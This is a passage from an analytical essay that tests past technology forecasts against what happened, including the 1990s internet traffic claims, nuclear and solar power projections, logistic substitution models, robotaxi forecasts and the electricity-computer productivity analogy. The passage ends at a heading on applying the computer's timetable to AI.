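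The claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year, was badly wrong. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko collected what data they could from networks that published any. Their paper *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998), which appeared six months after the government's report, put growth at about 100% a year. They later estimated that American networks carried 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997 and 20,000 to 35,000 at the end of 2000. If traffic had doubled every 100 days over those three years, it would have risen about 2,000-fold, to between 5 and 8 million terabytes a month.

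Their estimates had wide margins of error because most companies kept their traffic figures private. A separate series in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) shows traffic growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year between 1997 and 2000, which is faster than Odlyzko thought but far less than a factor of 12.5.

Internet traffic did double every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, when the web first reached the public, but people kept quoting that rate after growth had slowed. UUNET's way of measuring also exaggerated growth. Galbi (2000), in *Growth in the "New Economy"*, cites a company source who said that UUNET multiplied bandwidth by distance, so extending a network from 100 miles to 1,000 at the same speed counted as tenfold growth.

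In a 2010 message to a network operators' mailing list, Odlyzko summarised what many engineers had told him. Those at large networks were convinced by the late 1990s that the claim was false, but they did not discuss it in public. Some felt loyal to a small profession, and reports of rapid internet growth helped engineers argue for bigger budgets.

Simple arithmetic could have exposed the error. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko notes that most people connected through modems, usually for less than an hour a day, and received about 5,000 bits a second while connected. If 150 million Americans had received data at that rate for a full hour every day, they would have generated roughly 10,000 terabytes a month. Businesses and universities added to this traffic, but they did not generate hundreds of times that amount.

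Companies and investors acted on the claim. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre could not keep up. Coffman and Odlyzko attribute the telecommunications crash of 2000 to investors realising that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded demand. Much of the fibre was unlit, with no equipment sending signals through it.

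The most relevant criterion here is suppliers' capital intensity. A network company pays for trenches, cable and equipment years before it earns the money back, and it cannot recover much by digging up the cable. This criterion correctly implies that use will slow when capacity runs short, as it did in 1997. Odlyzko's correspondents recalled that manufacturers lacked equipment that could handle the load and that local telephone companies were slow to supply lines. As companies caught up in 1997 and 1998, capacity grew very fast, which made the claim about traffic more believable.

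A forecaster who relied only on the criterion in 1998 would have wrongly expected the shortage to last. Cable was expensive to lay, but each strand could carry more and more. Galbi quotes an executive at the equipment maker Lucent, who said that the performance of optical equipment for its price had improved 100-fold over a decade. Coffman and Odlyzko report that doubling the capacity of one British academic link in 1998 raised its traffic by less than a third.

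Galbi's figures also suggest that the excess came from more than the length of cable. The total length of American fibre grew steadily between 1994 and 1998, by 16% to 19% a year. The new local companies' fibre grew much faster, from 640,000 miles in 1995 to 4.7 million in 1999. Even a company that forecast demand correctly could be hurt by competitors building on inflated forecasts, and investors in AI data centres run the same risk. Global Crossing planned its transatlantic cable on the assumption that traffic would double each year, which was about right, but it had not expected so many others to lay cables too.

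Odlyzko's own forecast was also too high, even though it drew on carefully measured growth. He and Coffman saw reasonable arguments that traffic would keep doubling each year until 2010, a thousandfold rise from 2000. In the series from *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, it rose about 180-fold. Growth has since slowed much further, to 23.4% in 2023 and 16.9% in 2024 at the internet exchange points studied in *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025).

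### Network effects and inherited infrastructure across the four cases

Network effects mattered most where a product had to build its own network. A Picturephone owner could see only a few dozen people, while a mobile phone owner could call anyone with a telephone and a satellite subscriber could watch most of the programmes that cable already carried. Of the three, only the Picturephone stalled, though this comparison relies on hindsight.

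Inherited infrastructure can speed a technology's adoption while limiting how heavily people use it, so its effect is less simple than the criteria imply. Telephone lines let tens of millions of households go online without new wiring, which is a good part of why such high forecasts of internet users could come true. But the lines also limited what each household could do. According to FCC figures that the Department of Commerce reproduced, a three-and-a-half-minute video took 46 minutes to download over the usual modem. A forecaster who counted the lines as an advantage for both adoption and use would have overestimated traffic.

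The rule also gave no date in two of the four cases, mobile phones and satellite television. For mobile phones, no date was better than the forecast AT&T is supposed to have received. For satellite television it was worse, because the managers who ignored the conflicting differences and picked cable as the comparison got a usable answer.

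## Energy and vehicle forecasts compared with what happened

Energy forecasts test three criteria that hardly mattered for telephones and television: capital intensity, replicability and regulatory chokepoints. A nuclear power station costs billions of dollars, takes years to build and needs a licence, whereas factories make solar panels by the million. Official forecasts were far too high for nuclear power and far too low for solar. Other forecasters tried to predict the whole energy system with one formula borrowed from studies of industrial products.

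### The substitution model

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, described how a new product takes a market from an old one. Their formula is

f/(1 − f) = exp(2a(t − t0))

where f is the new product's share of the market, t0 is the year in which the two have equal shares, and 2a is the yearly growth rate of the ratio between them. This is the logistic curve with its ceiling fixed at 100% and 2a in place of b. Fixing the ceiling removes the quantity that is hardest to estimate from early data, so a forecaster needs only two points.

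Suppose a new material has 2% of a market in 1980 and 5% in 1985. The ratio f/(1 − f), where f is the market share, rises from 0.0204 to 0.0526, and its natural logarithm rises from −3.89 to −2.94, or 0.19 a year. At that rate, the logarithm reaches zero, meaning equal shares, in 2000, and the new material has 90% of the market by 2012. But if its share in 1985 was really 4%, the date of equal shares moves to 2007.

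Fisher and Pry found that the formula fitted a wide variety of substitutions, including changes in how manufacturers made steel and paint. They assumed that once a new product has a few per cent of the market, it will eventually take the whole market. With that assumption, a formula that describes completed substitutions can be used to forecast new ones, but it can't predict that a product will stall at 20%.

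### World energy to the year 2000

Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, applied the model to energy, treating wood, coal, oil, natural gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for one market. Because there were more than two competitors, they let each newer source's share grow along its own logistic curve and each declining source's share shrink along one. The oldest source still gaining share got whatever was left. As newer sources grow, that remainder shrinks, and the source starts its own decline.

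The curves fitted world data from 1860 to 1974 almost perfectly. A new source took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market, so the ratio of its share to the rest of the market grew by only 4.6% a year. Wars and slumps seemed to make no lasting difference, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that it was as though the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". When they fitted the curves only to data from 1900 to 1920 and projected them to 1970, the final error was about seven percentage points. That is impressive over fifty years, but the test was not independent because they had derived the model's rules from similar histories.

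Nuclear power's history was too short to fit a curve to, so they set its share in 2000 at 6%, partly on the basis of power stations that governments and utilities had planned, and tried 10% as a variant. *Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2007) compared Marchetti's curves for the fossil fuels with what happened.

| Source | Forecast share of world energy, 2000 | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
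| Natural gas | 52% | about 25% |
| Oil | 25% | about 37% |
| Coal | 10% | about 25% |
| Nuclear power | 6%, or 10% in the variant | 6% to 7% |

The figure for nuclear power was about right, but it came from judgment and construction plans rather than the fitted curves. The curves for West Germany, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands forecast that oil would virtually disappear by 2000. Marchetti and Nakicenovic asked what cars would then run on and suggested methanol or hydrogen, among other fuels.

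Their graph was influential anyway. According to *Toward a New Energy History* (Gross and Needham, 2026), graphs with very similar assumptions informed energy policy across the richer countries in the 1970s, and one appeared in President Carter's 1977 energy plan.

The energy historian Vaclav Smil objected that Marchetti was wrong to think nothing could disturb the system. Devezas and colleagues report his argument that many forces began to reshape energy use after 1973, and that the shares of the main fuels largely stopped changing. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had dismissed the 1973 oil price rise because similar price changes in the past had not altered the rates of substitution, but the cause of that regularity was unknown and it did not continue.

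A fuel's market share can also fall while its use grows. *Energy at the Crossroads* (Smil, 2006) notes that wood, straw and other plant fuels fell below half of the world's energy in the 1890s and supply about a tenth of it now. Yet people burned roughly twice as much of them at the end of the twentieth century as at the start. Gross and Needham conclude that new energy sources almost never wholly replace old ones.

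Devezas and colleagues restored the model's regular pattern by merging oil and gas into one source and counting the energy that people saved through efficiency as a competitor. There is a case for counting efficiency, since the world got about 45% more output from each unit of energy in 2000 than in 1970. But anyone free to choose the competitors afterwards can make many histories fit. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, refitted the model to data from 1965 onwards and got a picture quite unlike the earlier one. In the new picture, renewables grow entirely at the expense of nuclear power. In another version of the analysis, gas and renewables take share from coal and oil.

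Applying the seven criteria in 1979 would have raised doubts about gas in particular. Marchetti and Nakicenovic observed that gas often grew unusually fast until it had as much as 10% of a market, and suggested that suppliers could at first use existing distribution pipes. If so, those pipes account for part of the early growth, and the advantage would end once they were full and suppliers had to pay for new ones. The criteria don't help with coal, because they cover only how a new technology arrives, not how fast an old one declines.

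### A thousand gigawatts of nuclear power

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, forecast that the country would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. One large reactor supplies about a gigawatt. Gielecki and Hewlett, in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, compare that forecast with the 99 gigawatts in place in May 1994. Utilities added very little afterwards. Smil quotes a 1974 Commission forecast of 1,200 gigawatts, about twelve times the actual capacity.

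Cautious forecasts were also too high. In 1979 GAO estimated that nuclear capacity would reach 152 gigawatts even if the government issued no more construction permits and utilities finished only the plants that already had one. But utilities abandoned many of those plants.

Slower growth in electricity use explains a large part of the error. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1984) reports that demand grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 and by 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. Most utilities had extended the old trend without allowing for prices or economic growth. Over the 28 years from 1972 to 2000, growth of 7.1% a year multiplies demand by 6.8, and growth of 2.6% a year multiplies it by about 2. If the Commission had assumed the old trend and been right about everything else, the lower growth alone would have cut 1,200 gigawatts to about 360.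 Other causes must account for the fall from 360 to 99.

Rising construction cost is the main candidate explanation for why nuclear power fell short of forecasts. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, put the cost of a typical reactor completed in 1971 at $430 per kilowatt of capacity, in 1982 dollars and excluding interest. One completed in 1978 cost $1,020, and the median for those due between 1983 and 1987 was $1,725. Coal plants also became more expensive, but by less, and utilities could build them in about half the time. By the office's count, utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983, over twice the number of coal units they cancelled.

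Licensing is harder to separate from cost, because new safety rules raised costs by forcing builders to redo work. Reactors that received permits between 1966 and 1971 took 60 to 80 months to build, and those with permits from the next few years took 120 on average. In one of the office's worked examples, stretching construction from 8 years to 12 raises the real cost of a plant by only about 14%. The work done during the delay added more. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) traced 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Safety rules, changing designs and poor planning all contributed to these costs.

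Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, tried to estimate who was responsible for overruns by modeling one well-run and one badly run plant from the 1980s. Rework made up 48% of the extra cost, and they attributed 36% of the rework to the regulator, or about 17% of the total extra cost. This figure is uncertain because they first assumed how competent the engineers and builders were, then attributed the rest to the regulator. Comparisons of real plants also suggest that licensing was only part of the problem. Under the same federal regulator, the Shoreham plant on Long Island was on course to cost $3,500 per kilowatt and Duke Power's McGuire plant $840. Utilities that had built reactors before built them more cheaply.

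The nuclear boom ended before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Utilities placed their last order in 1978, and they cancelled or indefinitely postponed every order they had placed since 1975.

A forecaster in 1972 could have known that nuclear power did badly on all three criteria. A utility had to pay for a reactor years before selling any electricity from it, builders had to adapt the plant to each site, and every plant needed its own permission. Coal plants were the natural reference technology, since the same companies bought them and connected them to the same grid. Nuclear power did worse than coal on each criterion, so by the rule, coal's history set a limit that nuclear power should not exceed. Orders for reactors were also too low. Utilities ordered 23 a year during the boom of 1965 to 1973. At that rate they would have ordered about 670 by 1993, but 1,200 gigawatts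 required roughly 1,000.

Of the criteria, a forecaster could most easily have misjudged replicability. Manufacturers offered standard reactor designs and even sold some plants at fixed prices, so the technology looked repeatable. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the four standard designs that American utilities built in quantity and found that costs rose for all four, and that the first plant was the cheapest for three of them. The site, the rest of the plant and the workforce varied even when the reactor was standard. France did somewhat better when one firm built the same model repeatedly.

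### Solar power and the flat line

Forecasts of solar power were wrong in the other direction. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy policy, publishes a yearly *World Energy Outlook* that other modellers rely on.

| IEA projection | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Capacity grows 16–32% a year, 1998–2010 | It grew 38% a year on average |
| In 2010: 294 gigawatts worldwide by 2030 | The world passed that around the end of 2016 |
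| In 2018: yearly additions fall to 90 gigawatts by 2035 | The world added more than 500 gigawatts in 2024 |

The growth rates come from Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, which points out how much such a gap matters. Over ten years, capacity grows almost sixfold at 19% a year and 25-fold at 38%. The 294-gigawatt figure comes from the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*, and the forecast of declining additions comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

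The IEA's outlooks underestimated solar power in the same way for years. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares successive outlooks with the real figures. Each outlook starts from the latest actual installations, which are higher than in the previous outlook, and then holds them roughly constant. In the IEA's defence, its scenarios follow from stated assumptions about government policy, and it does not present them as predictions. But pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports that even the most progressive scenarios since 1993 were far too low, so cautious assumptions about policy cannot be the only cause. Greenpeace, which had good reason to be optimistic, was also too low between 2007 and 2010.

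The criteria would have given a better forecast than the flat line. Solar panels are small and identical everywhere, a household can buy a few, and the electricity grid is already there. Most importantly, their price was falling as production grew. A forecaster in 2010 who considered whether panels were improving as they spread had no reason to expect installations to stop growing that year. However, the criteria don't give a growth rate.

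Forecasts based on cost trends do better. The usual rule, Wright's law, is that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20%, five doublings cut the cost to about a third. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues tested this method on the past records of more than 50 technologies, then used it to make probabilistic forecasts for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers. They note that most energy models had overestimated the cost of renewables and underestimated how much people would install. For American reactors, however, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of capacity.

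This better record is for costs, and not necessarily for diffusion. Way and colleagues make their cost forecasts conditional on deployment, so the forecasts require a separate estimate of how much the world will install. Wright's law describes how panel costs fall as production grows, but not how many more panels people buy as a result.

Smil criticized other people's forecasts, but he also failed to foresee the fall in solar costs. In 2006 he pointed out that the price of silicon for solar cells had more than doubled, and warned that "there is no Moore's law for energy systems". The silicon shortage ended, and the price of solar modules fell by roughly 90% in the 2010s. His forecast about market share has held up better. He expected any new energy source to need decades to reach 15% to 20% of its market, and solar panels generated about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024.

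### From horses to self-driving taxis

Nakicenovic then applied the substitution model to American roads in *The Automobile Road to Technological Change* (1986). He treated cars and the horses used for road transport as competitors for one market. The car's share closely followed Fisher and Pry's curve, rising from about 10% to 90% in roughly a dozen years around the First World War. Once the horses had gone, the number of cars grew much more slowly.

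That history has become a favourite example of how quickly transport can change. Tony Seba, an entrepreneur and co-founder of the think tank RethinkX, shows audiences two photographs of Fifth Avenue in New York, one from 1900 with a single car among the carriages and one from 1913 with a single horse among the cars. In *Rethinking Transportation 2020–2030* (2017), Seba and James Arbib forecast that within ten years of regulators approving self-driving cars, fleets of self-driving electric cars would carry 95% of American passenger miles. They expected approval around 2021. Their argument rested mainly on price, as they expected a ride to cost about 16 cents a mile, far less than running one's own car.

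The ten years are not over, and they could be counted from more than one date. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In August 2023, California let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, day and night. Counted from the later date, the ten years end in August 2033.

In February 2026 Waymo reported 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Even at a generous ten miles a ride, that is about 200 million miles a year, or 0.007% of the roughly 3 trillion that Americans drive. Ten times as many rides would still come to less than 0.1%. If fleets had 1% of the miles after one year and were on course for the forecast 95% after ten, their share by then, after two and a half years, would have been about 3.4% under Fisher and Pry's formula.

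For fleets to reach 95% of miles by August 2033, the ratio of fleet miles to other miles would have to grow more than fivefold every year. Waymo's rides more than tripled in 2025. If the ratio tripled every year until 2033, which would be extraordinary, fleets would have only about a fifth of the miles, though even that would transform American transport.

Including other companies does not change the comparison much. Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the car, and Amazon's Zoox opened in Las Vegas that September. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides in its best week of that autumn. The report's other milestones are also late. It forecast that world oil demand would peak at 100 million barrels a day around 2020, but demand has since gone higher. On price, Obi, a company that compares fares, found in 2025 that an average Waymo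 ride in San Francisco cost about $20, several dollars more than an Uber or a Lyft.

The horse-to-car comparison leaves out most of what the criteria ask about.

| Criterion | Cars replacing horses | Fleets replacing private cars | Favours fleets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital intensity, users | Buyers paid hundreds of dollars | Riders pay a fare | Yes |
| Capital intensity, suppliers | Makers sold each car and got their money back | Somebody must own every car, plus depots and chargers | No |
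| Replicability | The same car worked in any town | Companies map and test each city before opening | No |
| Regulatory chokepoint | States registered cars and some licensed drivers | States decide whether a company may operate, and can change their minds | No |
| Inherited infrastructure | Roads, many of them poor | Paved roads and smartphones | Yes |

Regulators can take a company's self-driving cars off the road after one accident, whereas nobody in 1910 could remove every Ford from a city's streets for that reason. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving business, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year.

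Because the differences point both ways, the rule would have given no date in 2017. A forecaster could have used it to say that the twelve years cars took to replace horses were no guide to robotaxi fleets, and to name the three criteria that explain why. Nakicenovic also counted vehicles, while RethinkX forecast miles, which depend on how heavily people use each vehicle. And when cars replaced horses, most American households had neither, so the car was often their first private transport. To switch to robotaxis, people would have to give up a car they have already paid for.

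### Errors that no criterion covers

The nuclear forecast was wrong for two kinds of reason, which mattered about equally by the rough arithmetic above. Slower growth in demand cut the expected capacity by a factor of 3.3, and everything else, mostly cost and licensing, cut it by a further 3.6. The criteria apply only to the second factor, because they compare one technology with another and don't predict how much electricity Americans will want. Few people foresaw the slowdown in demand. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes a set of models from the early 1970s that all greatly overestimated the country's energy use in 2000. The one forecast that came close was meant to show that a future powered by renewable energy was possible, not to predict energy use.

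Government policy helped solar power grow, roughly the reverse of what demand did to nuclear power. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, and China then built factories on a scale that no trait of the panel implied. Interest rates also matter, since nearly all the cost of solar power comes at the start. When the IEA revised its assumptions about borrowing costs in 2020, its outlook for wind and solar rose considerably, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021). A forecaster can tell from a technology's high upfront cost that borrowing costs will matter, but not what they will be.

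Robotaxis are far behind the forecast, and no shock is needed to explain the delay. The need for supplier capital, city-by-city preparation and state permission was already visible in 2017, so the criteria would have pointed to a delay. But they would have wrongly rated solar panels as easy to spread in 1980, when panels were still too expensive for most buyers, because the criteria leave out profit.

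A forecaster can guard against part of this by forecasting separately how many power stations people will need and what share of new ones will be nuclear. The history of coal plants is some help with the share. The Atomic Energy Commission's figure in gigawatts combined the two, so an error about how much electricity refrigerators and air conditioners would use also made its forecast of nuclear capacity wrong.

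## Electricity and computers as guides to when productivity rises

The forecasts of telephones, reactors and robotaxis were mostly about how much people would use a technology. Economists have also twice used history to forecast when a technology will raise output per hour, with much the same argument each time. In 1990 Paul David, the economist who had explained the reaper's spread, used electricity as the reference technology for computers. In 2026 the bank Goldman Sachs used computers as the reference technology for AI. Enough time has passed to check David's forecast against what happened, which gives some idea of how far to trust Goldman's.

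### From shafts to wires

Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires* how the overhead shafts of a steam-powered factory turned from morning to night, no matter how many machines were in use. A single broken shaft could stop a whole room, and workers in a large plant often had to maintain thousands of feet of shafts and belts and thousands of oilers.

American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, and they changed over in three steps.

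- **Line shaft drive.** An electric motor replaced the steam engine, and the shafts and belts stayed.
- **Group drive.** From the 1890s, engineers divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. A firm could now stop one department while the others ran, and often used 20% to 25% less coal.
- **Unit drive.** Each machine had its own motor, so the shafts disappeared. This became the usual method only after the First World War.

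Unit drive helped factory owners more by letting them rearrange the factory than by saving power, because fuel for power was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product. Owners could also use travelling cranes anywhere, put up lighter buildings and extend them without stopping production. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, reported that factories often got 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers.

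Manufacturers therefore knew of the gain about twenty years before it appeared in national figures. The table's data come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Yearly growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 1.4% |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3% |
| 1919 | 53% | 1.1% |
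| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% |

The cost of reorganising and owners' existing investment in steam equipment help to explain the delay. Few manufacturers would scrap a working plant, and power companies found it easier to sell to firms building new ones. Machine makers were also slow, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models for unit drive. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Electricity from power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

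David and Wright measure the surge by total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a cause common to nearly all of them.

Electricity was not the only cause of the rise in productivity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe to the United States, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to use labour better just as electricity gave them a way to do it. Britain offers a rough check on how much causes other than electricity mattered. By the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones, but total factor productivity growth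 in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suggest that managers' experience and workers' schooling explain part of the gap with the United States. Countries can therefore adopt a technology to the same extent and gain very different amounts from it.

### David's argument about computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reports that US output per hour grew by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.1% a year afterwards.

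David answered Solow by comparing the computer to the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, first in a working paper, *Computer and Dynamo*, and then in a 1990 article. He argued that anyone looking for the effects of electricity in 1900 would have been just as disappointed. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats David's figures for that time, when 3% of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power. David estimated that computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as factory electrification had at the start of the century.

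He also showed that a cost-cutting technology adds most to productivity growth only after it has spread to more than half of its possible uses. Suppose a converted factory needs 30% fewer hours for the same output, and conversions follow an S-curve. Few factories convert each year at first, so average productivity hardly rises. Conversions are fastest at the halfway point, and productivity growth peaks slightly later, when about 54% of factories have converted. Electric motors began to supply more than half of American factory power around 1919, just as the surge began.

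Later, in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), David wrote that his analogy had shown only that disappointment with computers was premature, not that a productivity surge had to follow or when. He warned against expecting computers to follow the same curve as electric motors.

### Scoring the forecast

Output per hour then surged, growing by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as Frey notes, before slowing again around 2004. People who had concluded from Solow's remark that computers would never raise productivity much were wrong, and David was right to tell them to wait.

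The effect was also similar in size. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, quoted in Econlib (2007), calculated that information and communication technologies had added at least as much to American growth over 25 years as electricity had over a comparable period.

The timing is harder to judge because David gave no date, and a forecaster could have derived one from his analogy in several ways. Factory productivity surged about four decades after the first central power station opened in 1882, and about two decades after motors reached 5% of factory power.

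| How to copy electricity's delay | Date of the surge |
|---|---|
| 40 years after the first commercial computers, in the early 1950s | Early 1990s |
| 20 years after computers reached 5% of the services of business equipment, in 1985 | 2005 |
| 40 years after the microprocessor, in 1971 | 2011 |
| 40 years after the IBM personal computer, in 1981 | 2021 |
| What happened | About 1995 to 2004 |

The first method works well. The second, which matches the two technologies by how far they had spread, predicts that the surge would start in about the year it actually ended. Nobody in 1990 had a good reason to prefer one starting date to the others, so the analogy was useful for predicting a surge but not its timing.

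David's halfway rule did better than any of the copied delays except the first. Computers supplied 18.4% of equipment services in 1992. At the growth rate he assumed for the following years, they would have passed half in about 1999, in the middle of the surge. This is weak support for the rule, because his figures for computers allow for improvements in quality, while his figures for motors count only horsepower.

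### Triplett's objection about prices

Jack Triplett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, rejected the analogy in 1998, when the surge had barely begun to show in the statistics. By his figures, the price of computing power had fallen more than 2,000-fold in about 45 years, while the price of electricity began to fall only in its fourth decade. He estimated that the two price histories differed by a factor of a thousand or more.

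Triplett thought this difference had changed the order in which people adopted the two technologies. Mills beside streams kept their water wheels because water power was still cheaper, so electricity spread first to new factories in new places and replaced the old methods much later. Computers replaced adding machines and punched-card sorters almost at once. Firms also computerised their most valuable tasks first and moved on to less valuable ones as prices fell. As a student, Triplett had to wait to use the university's computer, but by 1998 he had one on his desk that sat idle until he needed it. On this view, most of the large gains had already arrived, and there was no reason to expect a boom like that of the 1920s.

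David replied that Triplett was using the wrong price. A firm pays for hardware and software together, and software prices had fallen much more slowly. Both economists' figures are shown below as yearly rates. Triplett's 2,000-fold fall in price works out to about 16% a year.

| What was bought | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, hardware only | First 45 years | About 16% |
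| Computer services, with software | 1987–1993 | 7.9% |
| Electric power | 1892–1902 | 1.3% |
| Electric power | The following decade | 6.8% |
| Electric power | 1912–1920 | 10% |

David matched the 1890s with 1987–1993 because both periods came about 16 to 22 years after their technology's start. In that comparison, Triplett was right that computers were getting cheaper faster than electricity. But the difference was much less than a thousandfold, and electricity later caught up.

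The surge counts against Triplett's conclusion. Computing prices had been falling steeply for decades, so if cheap computing had been enough to raise productivity, it should have done so well before 1995. David mainly answered that the speed of the change depends on how easily firms can alter the rest of how they work.

### Whether the forecast was right for the stated reason

David's explanation was that firms had to reorganise their work around the new technology, and the best recent evidence for it comes from Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports that Peng compared American industries during the computer era. The industries that gained most were those that invested most in redesigning their work, rather than those that bought computers earliest or spent most on hardware. Goldman estimates that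 each dollar of hardware required at least $1.70 for software, data systems and reorganisation, and that spending on reorganisation took off only in the mid-1990s, when the productivity surge began.

This fits David's account closely but does not prove it. Industries with the most to gain from computers had the best reason to pay for redesign, so some of them might have done well anyway. Goldman also attributes the delay to high prices and network effects. Semiconductors and telecommunications equipment stayed expensive through the 1980s and became cheaper after regulators intervened and competition increased, which partly supports Triplett's argument about prices. Applications such as the internet were worth little until enough people used them. Part of the surge also came from the industries that made computers and chips, whose own productivity rose very fast. Factory electrification had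 no equally large counterpart.

The rapid improvement of computers may even have slowed productivity gains. David describes how general-purpose personal computers replaced machines built for one job, such as dedicated word processors. Software makers kept adding features, and office workers spent time on style sheets, upgrades and faults that had not existed before. Because the programs kept changing, firms could seldom settle into an efficient routine with them.

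A forecaster applying the seven criteria in 1990 would have found that computers and electricity required similar reorganisation, which mainly determines the productivity effect, but that computers were improving faster. If faster improvement brings gains sooner, electricity's forty years is an upper limit for computers. The productivity surge came a few years after that limit counting from the first commercial computers, and well within it counting from the microprocessor. If faster improvement can also delay gains, as David thought, forty years is not a limit.

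### The second surge that was due around 2013

The slowdown in productivity growth after 2004 raised the question of whether computers had finished making workers more productive. Syverson (2013), in *Will History Repeat Itself?*, compared output per hour in the computer era with output per hour in the electrification era, matching 1995 to 1915. Both eras had a long period of slow growth, about a decade of faster growth, and then a slowdown. In the electrification era, growth picked up again after the slowdown.

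Syverson offered this only as a possibility. Adding eighty years to the earlier era would have put the new acceleration at about 2013. In *Is the information technology revolution over?*, Oliner, Sichel and Byrne (2013) made a more cautious forecast from growth trends. They expected output per hour to grow by about 1.75% a year, below its long-run average of 2.25%, though they thought it could return to that average or exceed it. According to slides by Sichel, output per hour had grown by 1.56% a year from 2004 to 2012.

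No second surge came on that schedule. Growth was below even the cautious forecast for most of the 2010s. Marginal Revolution's *Productivity slowdown or measurement problem?* (2016) cites Syverson's estimate that the slowdown had cost the United States a cumulative $2.7 trillion in output by 2016. For this loss to be made up by the value of free digital services, which some people thought statisticians were missing, the benefits consumers got from digital industries beyond what they paid would have had to be five times as large as measured.

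More recent figures are harder to interpret. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. But the measure Frey prefers, from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, removes the effect of working people and machines harder, and it grew only 0.2% over the year.

Even the higher of these figures is only slightly above the average for 2004–2012 and well short of the 3% of the computer boom. If growth strengthens, economists may eventually identify a second surge, but it would have started at least ten years later than the overlay implies, and it would be hard to tell how much of it came from computers and how much from AI. Two similar curves over a few decades were a poor basis for a forecast because they didn't show why growth had picked up again in the 1930s or whether the same causes were present in 2013. One technology's history is usually a poor basis for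 a forecast for the same reason.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have proposed that measured productivity can fall before it rises because national statistics mostly leave out the money and time that firms invest in reorganising to use a new technology. Plotted over time, measured productivity follows the shape of a letter J.

Suppose a firm's staff work 1,000 hours a week and produce $100,000 of goods, or $100 an hour. The firm buys new software, and its staff spend 50 of those hours working out how to use it. They now produce only $95,000 of goods, so measured productivity falls to $95 an hour. The staff are as productive as before, because they also produce $5,000 worth of new methods each week, which measured productivity doesn't include.

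Once the redesign is complete, the 50 hours go back to production and the new methods raise output by 8%. Measured productivity rises from $95 to $108 an hour, or almost 14%, although the real improvement was 8%. The statistics therefore understate growth at the start and overstate it afterwards.

The J-curve makes early figures almost useless for judging a technology, because a slow start is consistent with either a large later payoff or none. Syverson (2018), in *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?*, listed four explanations for weak productivity at a time of optimism about technology: false hopes, poor measurement, gains that go to a few firms while others waste effort fighting over them, and delays in putting the technology to use. All four would produce low measured growth in the early years. Anyone who believes in the J-curve should therefore look for evidence that firms are making the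 hidden investments, since a dip alone doesn't show that they are.

### Moving the computer's timetable to AI

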